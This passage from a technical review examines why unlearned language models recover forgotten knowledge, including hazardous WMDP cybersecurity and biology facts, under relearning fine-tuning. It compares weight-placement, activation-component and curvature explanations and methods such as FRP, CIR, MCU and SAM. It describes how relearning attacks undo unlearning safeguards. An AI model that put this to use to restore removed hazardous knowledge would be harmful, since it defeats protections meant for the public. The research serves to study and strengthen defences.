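2. Give every weight two importance scores, where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero: Fᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · fⱼ / (rⱼ + ε) for the forget set, and Rᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · rⱼ / (fⱼ + ε) for the retain set.
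3. Square the change that unlearning made to each weight, which gives Dᵢⱼ.
4. Compute the cosine similarity of D with each set of importance scores, over all the linear layers together, and subtract: FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D).

In an invented example, a layer has two inputs and one output, and both weights are 0.1. The first input has strength 4 on forget text and 1 on retain text, and the second has strength 1 on forget text and 4 on retain text. The two weights then have forget scores of 0.4 and 0.025, and retain scores of 0.025 and 0.4. If unlearning changes only the first weight, the change has a cosine of 0.998 with the forget scores and 0.062 with the retain scores, and FRAG is 0.94. If it changes both weights equally, both cosines are 0.75 and FRAG is zero.

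Multiplying the whole update by ten would leave these results unchanged, so FRAG ignores the size of an update. An edit too small to unlearn anything could therefore still score highly. FRAG's practical advantage is that it scores a model with a billion weights in 25 seconds, while the shortest relearning run in the paper takes about half an hour.

### Distance and FRAG as predictors on TOFU

NPO and RMU illustrate how weight changes of similar size can be followed by very different amounts of relearning. In Llama-3.2-1B, the two methods moved the weights by almost the same amount on average, 0.748 for NPO and 0.769 for RMU. Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned the unlearned models for one epoch on retain data, forget data or both. Averaged over the three kinds of fine-tuning and three sizes of forget set, extraction strength rose by 0.122 in the NPO models and by 0.420 in the RMU models.

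FRAG also wrongly ranks RMU as more robust than NPO, giving RMU 0.004 per cent and NPO 0.000 per cent. It gets the order wrong in the three-billion-parameter model as well.

The main evidence for FRAG is a rank correlation between models' FRAG scores and how much they recovered after relearning on forget and retain data together. A correlation of −1 would mean that models with higher scores always recovered less, and one near zero would mean that the score was uninformative. Chen and colleagues excluded models whose utility had collapsed, which left 30 models from five methods, three sizes of forget set and two sizes of Llama. They also repeated the analysis without their own method, Forget-Retain Pruning (FRP), because they designed it on the same principle as FRAG.

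| Models | Distance, as published | FRAG, as published | FRAG, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | −0.36 | −0.78 | about −0.6 |
| 24, without FRP | −0.10 | −0.74 | about −0.3 |

The last column is recalculated from the results for individual models in the paper's appendix. The same calculation for the 24 models reproduces the published figure for distance exactly, but gives a much weaker correlation for FRAG than the published −0.74. Rounding explains little of this difference, since even the most favourable ordering of tied scores gives only −0.38. Chen and colleagues may have used more precise scores or slightly different models. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the −0.74 is best treated as unconfirmed.

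Much of FRAG's correlation with recovery comes from separating two kinds of edit. FRP and an earlier method called Selective Pruning set chosen weights to zero and leave the rest untouched. Gradient difference, NPO and RMU are dense methods, which change nearly every weight a little. The pruned models have FRAG scores between 0.2 and 5.8 per cent, while no dense model scores above 0.016 per cent. Pruned models also tend to recover less, so any score that separated the two groups would correlate with recovery. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that FRAG distinguishes dense methods from one another only coarsely. Among the 18 dense models, its correlation with recovery is about +0.1, based on the appendix figures.

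Across the same 18 models, distance correlates with recovery at +0.38, so models that moved further tended to recover more. The size of the forget set probably accounts for this, because unlearning more material moves the weights further and leaves more to regain. With gradient difference on the smaller Llama, for example, going from the smallest forget set to the largest increased the distance from 0.31 to 0.77 and the recovery from 0.17 to 0.43. This is evidence against using distance to compare models that had different amounts to forget, but it doesn't show that moving further makes a given piece of knowledge easier to recover.

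The evidence is also limited because all the runs use one random seed and the 30 models come from five methods, so they are not 30 independent tests. Chen and colleagues compared five ways of measuring importance on the same 15 models that they used to report FRAG's correlation for the smaller Llama. The correlations ranged from −0.92 for the version they adopted to +0.57 for one based on squared gradients. The idea that placement matters was therefore not enough to produce a good predictor, and the adopted version may have done best partly by chance.

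TOFU may also make the methods look better than they are, because the model learns the invented authors in a short fine-tuning run before unlearning begins. In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) avoid TOFU and MUSE because, they warn, tests on knowledge inserted this way may overestimate how well unlearning resists relearning.

### A large displacement that unlearns nothing

Chen and colleagues also tested the effect of distance with an untargeted edit, adding random noise to every weight in the feed-forward layers of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They compared the result with models that had unlearned cybersecurity material from WMDP. For relearning, they used only retain data.

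| Edit | L2 distance | WMDP accuracy before relearning | WMDP accuracy after relearning | MMLU before relearning | FRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 58.3% | 58.1% | 78.8% | – |
| RMU | 26 | 47.9% | 55.2% | 78.2% | 0.19% |
| Random noise | 404 | 56.2% | 53.5% | 74.0% | 0.39% |
| Selective Pruning | 464 | 51.5% | 51.3% | 76.4% | 3.15% |
| FRP | 443 | 42.9% | 41.7% | 66.8% | 9.20% |

The noise moved the model about 15 times as far as RMU did, but lowered its accuracy on the hazardous questions by only two points. Because the model had lost so little accuracy, relearning restored none. Someone who looked only at distance, or only at the change during relearning, would have judged the noisy model very robust.

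The test shows that distance alone cannot measure unlearning. It is weaker evidence against Siddiqui and colleagues, who used distance to compare image classifiers that had already lost accuracy on the forget set. This is because there is no reason to expect distance to predict the recovery of knowledge that a model never lost.

The test also justifies subtracting the retain-set cosine in FRAG. Noise changes every weight, including those that matter for the forget set. Its cosine with the forget-set scores is about 38 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for FRP. The subtraction lowers the noise's score to 0.39 per cent, but that is still about twice RMU's, although RMU removed ten points of accuracy and the noise removed two. Therefore, neither a high FRAG score nor a large distance proves unlearning.

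### Choosing the weights to remove

FRP tests the argument directly by building a model to fit it. Within each row of a feed-forward layer's weight matrix, Chen and colleagues rank the weights by forget-set importance, retain-set importance and absolute size. They score each weight by adding its forget-set and size ranks and subtracting its retain-set rank, using two constants to adjust the balance. In their standard setting, they then zero the top-scoring 3 per cent of weights in each row.

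The comparison with Selective Pruning is the most informative because both methods set weights to zero and can move the model nearly the same distance. It uses Llama-3.2-1B and the largest TOFU forget set, and the relearning step trains on forget and retain data together.

| Method | Share of weights removed | L2 distance | Extraction strength before relearning | Rise during relearning | Utility before relearning |
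|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Pruning | 2.5% | 86.3 | 0.274 | 0.173 | 0.539 |
| FRP | 1.5% | 89.1 | 0.090 | 0.079 | 0.483 |
| Selective Pruning | 5% | 120.1 | 0.131 | 0.144 | 0.499 |
| FRP | 4% | 122.8 | 0.054 | 0.049 | 0.366 |

At matched distances, extraction strength rose two to three times as much after Selective Pruning as after FRP, which is good evidence that the choice of weights matters. However, FRP left the model with lower utility in both pairs, and some of its robustness may come from that damage. For comparison, the retrained model has a utility of 0.593. On Qwen, FRP lowered the MMLU score by 12 points, while RMU lowered it by less than one.

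Chen and colleagues also compare FRP with RMU at similar levels of utility, and FRP recovers 1.9 to 4.9 times less. Matching utility controls for general damage but not for distance, since FRP moves the smaller Llama more than a hundred times as far as RMU does. The result is therefore as consistent with the proximity argument as with theirs.

There is reason to think that the size of the change helps FRP. In the standard setting, the weights it set to zero were typically about 0.023 in size, judging from the distance and the number of weights removed. Relearning used the same low learning rate as in Siddiqui and colleagues' tests. At that rate, 500 steps could move a weight by no more than about 0.005, and one epoch on TOFU probably takes fewer steps than that. Relearning therefore couldn't have restored a typical pruned weight to its original value, however strong its gradient, and any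 recovery had to come from changes elsewhere.

The pattern of recovery doesn't quite match the gradient argument either. If FRP works because the retain set never activates the changed weights, its advantage over NPO should be greatest when relearning uses only retain data. In the larger Llama, FRP had no advantage in that case, as extraction strength rose by 0.028 after FRP and 0.026 after NPO. When forget data were added, it rose by 0.079 after FRP and 0.198 after NPO. In the smaller Llama, FRP's advantage was about as large with forget data as without.

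Longer relearning recovers much of the material. After ten epochs on forget and retain data, extraction strength reached 0.75 for the pruned FRP model and 0.37 for the retrained model, so the pruned model had kept something that helped it relearn. Its advantage over NPO, which reached 0.82, had become small.

### Forgetting that disturbs other knowledge

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, start from the damage that unlearning does to other knowledge. An update that makes a model less likely to name Paris as the capital of France can weaken the model's general handling of capitals as well as the link between Paris and France. In Llama-3.2-1B, they found that such an update weakened the knowledge that Madrid is the capital of Spain 84 per cent as much as it weakened the fact about Paris. Relearning on similar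 facts can repair the general handling of capitals, and the forgotten fact may return with it.

To test this, they ran unlearning 50 times on Llama-3.1-8B with the WMDP cybersecurity questions. They divided each run at the point where the loss on the retain set rose 0.1 per cent above its starting value. Then they fine-tuned each model on other hazardous facts from the same field. Accuracy on the test questions rose again, but at most to its level at the dividing point, so relearning could undo only the forgetting that happened after it.

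In Sondej and Yang's runs, the later forgetting was the fragile part, which is the opposite of what the proximity argument would suggest. The later part of a run presumably takes the model further from the original, and in Siddiqui and colleagues' classifiers, a smaller share of the lost accuracy was recoverable after longer unlearning with weight decay.

Sondej and Yang found the sharp threshold by trial and error, as the highest value at which the pattern held, so it is less impressive than it looks. All 50 runs used variants of their own method on one model and one dataset, though with different losses and settings. Disruption also increases as a run goes on, so the experiment can't easily separate forgetting that disrupts from forgetting that comes late. In their later work on *RepSelect*, Sondej and colleagues found that longer runs forgot more at first but resisted relearning less,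 which would fit either explanation.

CIR, the method that gives the paper its name, is designed to avoid the shared part. The gradient of a linear layer's weights combines the layer's input activations with the gradient at its output. Sondej and Yang identify what many of the forget-set texts have in common using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. They remove the average and the leading components from both the activations and the output gradients, then compute the weight update from what is left.

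They also tried masking individual weights, which left much more disruption for the same amount of unlearning than masking whole rows and columns of the weight matrix. The ratio of disruption to unlearning was 33 per cent for individual weights and 5 per cent for rows and columns. A column contains all the weights attached to one input, so this agrees with the gradient argument, in which the input determines whether a weight can move.

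Sondej and Yang report that CIR lowered accuracy after relearning at least 30 times as much as the best existing method they tested. This ratio exaggerates the practical difference, because the existing methods barely lowered accuracy and even a small improvement over them gives a large multiple. Results from a different group show the size of the effect more clearly.

### Dominant and minor components

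Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*) measured which directions in a model's activations change during unlearning and which of those changes relearning reverses. They recorded the outputs of the feed-forward layers in all 32 blocks of Llama-3.1-8B on forget-set text and computed the principal components of these outputs. The dominant components are the few directions that account for most of the variation, and the many others are the minor components.

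Write h₀, hᵤ and hᵣ for the activations in the original, unlearned and relearned models, and vₖ for the direction of component k. Two ratios describe what happens along it:

change ratio = |(hᵤ − h₀) · vₖ| / Σⱼ |(hᵤ − h₀) · vⱼ|

recovery ratio = (hᵤ − hᵣ) · vₖ / (hᵤ − h₀) · vₖ.

The change ratio is component k's share of the total change. A recovery ratio of 1 means that relearning fully reversed the change along that component, and 0 means that it reversed none of it.

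Gradient ascent on the WMDP cybersecurity facts mostly changed the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90 per cent of that change. Relearning reversed much less of the change in the minor components. Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern with NPO, RMU and three other variants, and with forget sets a quarter of the original size.

They explain it with a simplified model in which activations respond linearly to small changes in the weights, and the relearning text varies mainly in the same directions as the forget text. If σₖ² is the variance of component k, T the number of relearning steps and c a constant, the model predicts

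recovery ratio ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σₖ² · T).

A component with a hundredth of the dominant component's variance therefore needs a hundred times as many steps to recover the same fraction of its change. When the dominant component has recovered 95 per cent of its change, the minor one has recovered about 3 per cent.

Most of the change falls on dominant components, which is not very surprising because activations are already larger in those directions. In the simplified model, the change along each component is proportional to its usual spread, σₖ, so all components change by about the same amount relative to their spread. The recovery ratios are also less reliable for minor components, because dividing by a very small change magnifies noise.

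Experiments that alter the components give better evidence. Xiao and colleagues designed Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), which removes the average and the dominant components from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss. They combined it with RMU and with MLP Breaking, a loss from Sondej and Yang that pushes feed-forward outputs away from their original directions. To test relearning, they fine-tuned on 80 per cent of the facts and tested on the other 20 per cent. The table gives their results for cybersecurity, where the original model scored 57.6 per cent.

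| Unlearning method | Loss on Wikipedia text, relative to the original | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 1.207 | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU + MCU | 1.202 | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| MLP Breaking | 1.132 | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 1.105 | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 1.001 | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 1.001 | 25.9% | 31.6% |

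CIR made the largest difference, lowering accuracy after relearning by nearly 19 points. MCU lowered it by a further 5.6 points when added to CIR, but by less than 4 points without it. The four models that recovered almost completely were the ones whose loss on ordinary text had risen by at least 10 per cent, as Sondej and Yang would expect. But these models also lacked CIR's filter, so the table can't show whether the damage or the direction of the updates explains their recovery.

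In a further test, Xiao and colleagues changed only which directions MCU removed. Accuracy after relearning was 31.6 per cent when they removed the 32 dominant directions, 36.9 per cent when they removed the next 32, and 37.6 per cent when they removed 32 random ones, about the same as with no removal. The benefit therefore depended on removing the dominant directions. It also remained when they compared models that had forgotten equally well before relearning. Both models started at about 24 per cent, and the one with MCU recovered to 32.6 per cent, compared with 38.9 per cent for the one without it.

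The gains from MCU are modest, and the test sets are small. They contain a fifth of the questions, about 40 for cybersecurity and 29 for biology. On biology, the score after relearning was 29.7 per cent with no directions removed, worsened to 36.7 with two removed, and fell to 24.3 with four. Such large swings between neighbouring settings suggest that a difference of a few points may not be reliable.

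*RepSelect* connects these results on activations to changes in the weights. Sondej and colleagues simulated relearning with 50 steps on forget data and measured how much of the weight update fell in the 50 leading directions of the forget-set activations. Within the directions they analysed, these 50 accounted for 34 per cent of the update for relearning, between 33 and 41 per cent for four existing unlearning methods, and about 6 per cent for their own method, which suppresses those directions by design. The same 50 directions account for 36 per cent of the variation in activations on retain text, so they are not specific to the forgotten material.

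They then compared the methods at a fixed limit on how far the model's predictions on Wikipedia text could drift. Across three models and five datasets, their method reduced the probability of the forgotten answers after relearning by 4 to 40 times as much as the best alternative. A plausible reason is that their method avoids the directions that relearning uses, but it was the only method with a low overlap, and it also differs from the others in other ways.

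### Where the accounts agree and where they conflict

In all three accounts, relearning mainly repairs the parts of the model that the relearning data activate, and the mathematics is closely related. If every activation in the relearning data is orthogonal to some direction v, a gradient step can't change how the layer responds to v, because it only adds combinations of those activations to the rows of the weight matrix. For Chen and colleagues, v is a single input to the layer, while for Sondej and Yang, and for Xiao and colleagues, it can be a pattern across thousands of inputs. Models often store information in such patterns, which a score computed one input at a time could miss. The result about v holds strictly only for plain gradient descent, since Adam rescales each weight's update separately and can mix these patterns.

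Distance may still matter. Neither the CIR study nor the minor-components study compares L2 distances, so their more robust models may also have moved further. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) made small language models less toxic by training them until a classifier could no longer tell the activations for toxic text from those for harmless text. These models resisted relearning better than models trained with NPO or a related preference method. The changes reached deeper into the network and were more concentrated on neurons that encode toxicity. This fits the view that placement matters, but here too the deeper changes may also have been larger.

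The findings conflict on whether disruption makes forgetting easier to reverse. In Sondej and Yang's experiment, forgetting became reversible once the retain-set loss had risen by 0.1 per cent. FRP does far more damage than that, yet in Chen and colleagues' tests models recovered less knowledge after FRP than after gentler methods. The length of relearning may explain the difference. Chen and colleagues usually relearned for one epoch, which is too short to rebuild the weights that FRP had set to zero. Sondej and Yang relearned for 100 epochs, and FRP had already lost most of its advantage after ten.

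## The case that curvature sets how many steps recovery takes

The number of steps relearning needs depends on the curvature of the loss, as well as on how far unlearning moved the weights and where it left them. Two models equally far from the original could therefore recover at very different speeds. The mathematics of this third explanation is simple for an idealised loss and plain gradient descent. It is harder to apply to language models, because they have a billion or more weights and relearning usually uses Adam.

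### Recovery on a quadratic loss

Suppose that a single weight w has to return to a value w*, and that the loss is ½·c·(w − w*)², where c is the curvature. The gradient is c·(w − w*), so one step of gradient descent with step size s multiplies the remaining distance by (1 − s·c). To shrink the distance from d to r therefore takes

k = ln(d/r) / −ln(1 − s·c) steps.

| Starting distance, as a multiple of the final distance | s·c | Steps needed |
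|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 22 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 29 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 44 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 230 |

Doubling the starting distance adds only 7 steps, because the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the distance. The number of steps is almost inversely proportional to the curvature, so a tenth of the curvature means about ten times as many steps. To add that many steps through distance alone, the weight would have to start about three billion times as far away.

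This comparison assumes a fixed step size. If s·c exceeds 2, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than before, so training diverges. A network has many directions with different curvatures but usually one learning rate, so the direction with the highest curvature limits the rate for all the others. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) states that larger curvature requires a smaller learning rate for stability, which increases the number of steps.

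Suppose the direction of recovery has a curvature of 1 and the steepest direction has a curvature of 10. A common safe choice of step size is 1 divided by the largest curvature, here 0.1, and recovery takes 22 steps. If the largest curvature rises to 100, the step size falls to 0.01 and recovery takes 230 steps, even though the curvature along the direction of recovery is still 1. Gradient descent can be slow when the condition number, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, is high.

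So relearning can be slowed either by flattening the loss along the direction of recovery or by sharpening it in other directions so that only small steps are stable. The second method depends on the optimiser, since some adjust their steps to the curvature. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* accepts that such optimisers, including Sophia and Muon, can converge faster, but argues that approximation errors leave them subject to the same control.

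Gradient ascent pushes a model uphill on the forget-set loss, so an unlearned model may stop near the top of a hill, where the curvature is negative, rather than near the bottom of a bowl. Each relearning step then multiplies the distance from the top by (1 + s·c), where s is the step size and c is the size of the curvature. Flatness therefore slows the escape from a hilltop, much as it slows the descent into a bowl. Getting ten times as far from the top takes about 24 steps when s·c is 0.1 and about 231 when it is 0.01.

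In the simplified model of Xiao and colleagues, variance plays the role of curvature, so the relearning loss is flatter along the minor components. Evidence that these components resist relearning therefore supports both the quadratic model and the argument about placement.

### How far Adam can move the weights

Adam weakens the link between curvature and speed, because it usually moves a weight by at most about the learning rate per step, however steep the loss. A sudden large gradient after many small ones can cause a larger step. Distance matters more under Adam than in the quadratic model, because when a weight moves at this maximum rate in one direction, doubling the distance doubles the number of steps instead of adding only a few.

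The limit on each weight gives a rough limit on the L2 distance that relearning can cover:

largest movement ≈ steps × learning rate × √(number of weights).

In their tests on TOFU, Chen and colleagues ran relearning for one epoch with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. TOFU has 4,000 questions, so an epoch on the forget and retain data together takes 125 steps if each step uses 32 questions. Llama-3.2-1B has about 1.24 billion weights, the square root of which is about 35,200. The weights can therefore move at most 125 × 10⁻⁵ × 35,200, or about 44.

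Dense unlearning methods such as NPO and RMU moved this model by less than 1 on average, well within the limit. If the change is spread evenly over the weights, Adam could cover even the highest of those averages in three steps. The pruning methods moved the model by more than 80, beyond the limit. Because they concentrate the change in a small share of the weights, the limit per weight is more informative for them. In 125 steps, a typical weight that FRP had set to zero could regain at most about 5 per cent of its old value.

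The number of steps is uncertain. Chen and colleagues give a batch size of 32 for retain-only relearning, but they also mention about 50 steps for relearning on the forget set. If they mean the largest forget set, which has 400 questions, this suggests batches of 8. With batches of 8, an epoch on all the data would take 500 steps, and the limit would rise to 176. Most of the pruned models would then be within the overall limit, but each zeroed weight could still regain only about a fifth of its old value.

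In practice, relearning moves the weights much less than the limit allows. Reaching the limit would require each weight to keep moving in the same direction at every step. If each weight moved up or down at random, 125 steps would cover a distance of about 4. Even that is several times the distance a dense unlearning method moves the weights, so whether a densely unlearned model recovers within an epoch depends on the direction in which relearning moves the weights, not on how far it can move them.

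Relearning only has to reach weights that give the same answers, so it also need not reverse the weight changes made by unlearning. One epoch of training on forget and retain data raised an FRP model's extraction strength from 0.062 to 0.120 and its utility from 0.405 to 0.484, although the zeroed weights must have remained far below their old values.

The retrained model shows that distance from the original can reveal little about how much training relearning takes. For the largest TOFU forget set, Chen and colleagues give its distance from the original as 3.3, compared with 1.3 for the RMU model. After one epoch on forget and retain data, extraction strength rose by 0.01 in the retrained model and by 0.64 in the RMU model. In the quadratic model with s·c at 0.1, starting 2.6 times as far away adds only about nine steps, and Adam's limit easily allows either distance. Neither calculation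 comes close to explaining the gap in recovery.

Much of the distance between the retrained and original models is probably unrelated to the forget set, because two fine-tuning runs on different data diverge in many ways. The RMU model only has to reverse a recent change, whereas the retrained model has to learn the facts for the first time.

### What happens when the learning rate and optimiser change

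Chen and colleagues also repeated the relearning test on Llama-3.2-1B, this time using the largest forget set and relearning on forget and retain data together. The table gives extraction strength after one epoch with AdamW.

| Learning rate | RMU | NPO | FRP | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before relearning | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 | 0.060 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.047 | 0.104 | 0.095 | 0.062 |
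| 10⁻⁵ | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 | 0.068 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.611 | 0.259 | 0.178 | 0.103 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.358 | 0.270 | 0.207 | 0.135 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.129 | 0.109 |

At the lowest rate, the RMU model looks almost as resistant as the retrained one. At twice that rate, it recovers far more than any other model. Adam's limit doesn't explain the jump, because even at 5 × 10⁻⁶ each weight could move by about 0.0006 in 125 steps, many times the typical change from dense unlearning. (The RMU and NPO models in these tests differ from the ones with published distances, so an exact comparison isn't possible.)

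A quadratic loss wouldn't produce such a jump in distance either, but the score might. Extraction strength counts only exact reproduction of the rest of a text. A model can therefore approach the right answers smoothly while its score stays near its minimum, then score much higher once its most likely next words are correct.

In the quadratic model with small steps, only the product of step size and number of steps matters, so doubling the learning rate should have the same effect as doubling the number of epochs. Chen and colleagues tested both. One epoch at 2 × 10⁻⁵ brought the RMU model to 0.611, the NPO model to 0.259 and the FRP model to 0.178. Two epochs at 10⁻⁵ brought them to 0.649, 0.200 and 0.161. The results roughly agree, but they don't show that curvature governs recovery, because the same relationship follows from Adam's roughly constant steps.

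The equivalence does not hold at higher learning rates. Five epochs at 10⁻⁵ brought the RMU model to 0.936, but one epoch at five times the rate brought it only to 0.358. Utility also fell at the higher rates, even in the retrained model, where it dropped from 0.593 before relearning to 0.541 at 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 0.446 at 10⁻⁴. These results are consistent with the larger steps being too big to remain stable along the directions of highest curvature. But Chen and colleagues didn't measure curvature in these runs, and noisy gradients from small batches could have similar effects.

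Changing the optimiser had an even larger effect. With plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the RMU model stayed at 0.035 and the others barely moved. SGD doesn't rescale the gradient, so each step moves the weight vector by the learning rate times the gradient's length. If that length were 1, 125 steps would cover at most 0.0125, about a sixtieth of the average displacement from NPO or RMU. For s·c to reach 0.1 at this learning rate, the curvature would have to be 1,000. The RMU model still stayed at 0.035 after adding momentum, which accumulates past gradients and can make steps up to ten times longer.

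These SGD runs are therefore not evidence that the models resist relearning, and Chen and colleagues exclude them from their comparison for this reason. They tried SGD at only one learning rate, and a much higher rate might have restored the knowledge.

Adagrad, an optimiser whose steps shrink as gradients accumulate, did restore it at the same nominal rate of 10⁻⁴. The RMU model reached 0.597, NPO 0.208 and FRP 0.137, without a large loss of utility. If a weight's gradient stays constant, Adagrad moves it at each step by 10⁻⁴ divided by the square root of the step number, for a total of about 0.0021 over 125 steps. AdamW at 2 × 10⁻⁵, which produced similar scores, would move it by 0.0025. The distance an optimiser can move each weight therefore predicts these results better than its nominal learning rate.

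### An upper bound on relearning delay

Tran and Woo offer the most explicit theory of how curvature affects relearning. Their relearning convergence delay, the accumulated gap between the relearning model's error and that of a model fully trained on the forget set, is in its exact form an integral over unlimited training time. The sum over K steps is an approximation to it. For plain gradient descent, with loss as the measure of error, they derive the bound

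delay ≤ (λ₁ / λₙ) × [ L(unlearned model) − L(fully trained model) ].

Both losses are on the forget set, and λ₁ and λₙ are the largest and smallest curvatures at the unlearned model. The first factor is the condition number, and the second is the excess loss that relearning has to remove.

The proof builds on the same idea as the quadratic model:

1. If the curvature is at least λₙ in every direction, the loss can't be nearly level while it is still far above its minimum. The squared length of the gradient is at least 2·λₙ times the excess loss.
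2. A step of size 1/λ₁ lowers the loss by at least the squared length of the gradient divided by 2·λ₁.
3. Together, these mean that each step leaves at most a fraction 1 − λₙ/λ₁ of the excess loss.
4. Adding up the remaining excess over all steps gives a geometric series, which sums to the condition number times the initial excess.

With an excess loss of 3 and a condition number of 10, for example, the delay is at most 30.

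The proof makes strong assumptions. The loss must be convex, meaning that it never curves downwards, and training must reach the same optimum from any starting point. The step size must equal 1 divided by the largest curvature at every step, and the condition number must never rise during training. The proof also treats the loss as exactly quadratic, because it expands the loss only to second order. Neural networks don't have convex losses, and practitioners rarely recompute the step size from the curvature.

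Even where the assumptions hold, an upper bound on the delay can't guarantee that relearning is slow, because raising the bound need not raise the delay. For example, a loss with a curvature of 1 in one direction and 0.001 in another has a condition number of 1,000, so the bound is 1,000 times the initial excess loss. But if the forgotten knowledge lies entirely along the steep direction, a single step of size 1 recovers all of it, and the delay equals the initial excess loss, a thousandth of the bound.

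A guarantee would need a lower bound on the delay for the particular model. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* discusses bounds for the best possible methods that use only gradients, and these also grow with the largest curvature. But these bounds describe the hardest loss function of a given curvature, so recovery from a particular unlearned model can still be much faster.

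The upper bound has a further problem for large networks, whose smallest curvature is often zero or close to it. For example, rescaling the weights that feed into a normalisation layer leaves the loss essentially unchanged, so the curvature in that direction is zero. The ResNet-50 image classifiers in Tran and Woo's experiments contain such layers. If no direction has negative curvature, as Tran and Woo assume, the smallest curvature is then zero, so the condition number is infinite and the bound puts no limit on the delay.

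Tran and Woo's experiments avoid the problem with the bound by measuring the delay directly. They relearned the forget set with gradient descent at step sizes of 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶, and on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, the ranking of unlearning methods stayed largely the same. This is weaker support than it appears, because if the steps are too small to change the model much, the delay is roughly the starting error multiplied by the number of steps, and it ranks the methods by how much they forgot. When the forget set consisted of whole classes, smaller steps did bring the scores closer together.

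A high delay can also come from general damage to the model. SalUn, which changes only the weights it identifies as most relevant to the forget set, had a high delay on TinyImageNet. But when it was used to forget a random 30 per cent of the images, accuracy on the retain set was 57 per cent, compared with 93 per cent for the retrained model.

Tran and Woo's own unlearning method, which uses noise and weight decay to raise the condition number, gave mixed results. It produced high delays in the classifiers. They also applied it to Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to stop the model from producing sexual images. They used Adam for relearning there because gradient descent alone could not train the model. Adding the noise component to two existing methods made relearning slightly faster, lowering the delay from 538 to 524 for one and from 530 to 525 for the other. Tran and Woo suggest that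 Adam's dynamics are responsible, which is plausible because the theory covers only gradient descent. But this makes the theory less relevant to models that people normally fine-tune with Adam.

### Flattening the forget loss

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, tried to slow relearning by making the loss flatter. They adapted sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that looks for weights whose loss stays low even after a small change to them. For unlearning, they used it to look for weights at which the model still fails on the forget set after the small change most harmful to unlearning. This change stands in for relearning.

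Each step of the method works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the forget loss, which is low when the model has forgotten.
2. Move the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises this loss fastest, which means towards remembering.
3. Compute the gradient again at that point.
4. Return to the starting weights and apply the second gradient, together with the usual gradient that protects the retain set.

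For small ρ, this is approximately the same as minimising the forget loss plus ρ times the length of its gradient. The method therefore penalises steep slopes directly. It also penalises curvature along the gradient indirectly, through the change in slope from one point to the next. Fan and colleagues used ρ = 0.01 by default.

They tested SAM and several other ways of smoothing the loss on Zephyr-7B, using the WMDP biology questions. Relearning used 20 to 60 examples from the forget set, and the scores after relearning are averages over five random draws. The table converts their published scores to accuracy on the hazardous questions, where chance is 25 per cent.

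| Method | MMLU after unlearning | Before relearning | 20 examples, 1 epoch | 60 examples, 1 epoch | 20 examples, 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 44% | 26% | 43% | 63% | 63% |
| NPO + SAM | 42% | 26% | 30% | 55% | 41% |
| NPO + curvature penalty | 43% | 25% | 38% | 57% | 48% |
| NPO + random noise during unlearning | 41% | 26% | 35% | 59% | 58% |
| Gradient difference | 43% | 27% | 55% | 64% | 64% |
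| Gradient difference + SAM | 46% | 28% | 35% | 56% | 47% |
| RMU | 57% | 34% | 61% | 64% | 64% |
| RMU + SAM | 57% | 34% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

SAM slowed the recovery of models unlearned with NPO or gradient difference. The NPO model reached 43 per cent after one epoch on 20 examples, while the model with SAM had reached only 41 per cent after three. By this measure, SAM made recovery about three times slower, though it also lowered the MMLU score by 2 points. But it didn't stop recovery. With 60 examples, the model with SAM reached 55 per cent in one epoch, not far below the 63 per cent for NPO alone.

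The benefit was much smaller for RMU, at 3 to 5 points. Fan and colleagues attribute RMU's weakness to its changing only three of the model's 32 layers, whereas relearning can change all of them. When they extended the SAM perturbation from layers 5 to 7 to layers 1 to 7, the loss looked smoother and the model resisted relearning better.

SAM's gains on MUSE were modest too. After relearning on passages from the Harry Potter books, NPO scored 67.5 on word-for-word recall and NPO with SAM scored 58.4, compared with 99.6 for the original model. On news articles, NPO scored 56.6 and NPO with SAM scored 51.5, compared with 58.3 for the original, so both unlearned models had recovered most of what they had forgotten.

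SAM also guards against much smaller changes than relearning can make. It covers movements of up to 0.01 in L2 distance, but by the formula for Adam's limit, one step at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ can move a model of seven billion weights by up to 0.84. Relearning could leave the protected neighbourhood in its first step, so SAM's success must depend on the loss staying flatter well beyond the region it checks.

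### Whether flatness was separated from distance

Fan and colleagues plotted the models' loss on the forget set and found that it changed sharply around the NPO model, but much more smoothly around the models with SAM or another smoothing method. On the retain set, the surfaces looked nearly the same for all the models. They conclude that resistance to relearning is closely related to the smoothness of the forget loss. The plots fit that conclusion, but they don't show how much of the difference in resistance comes from curvature.

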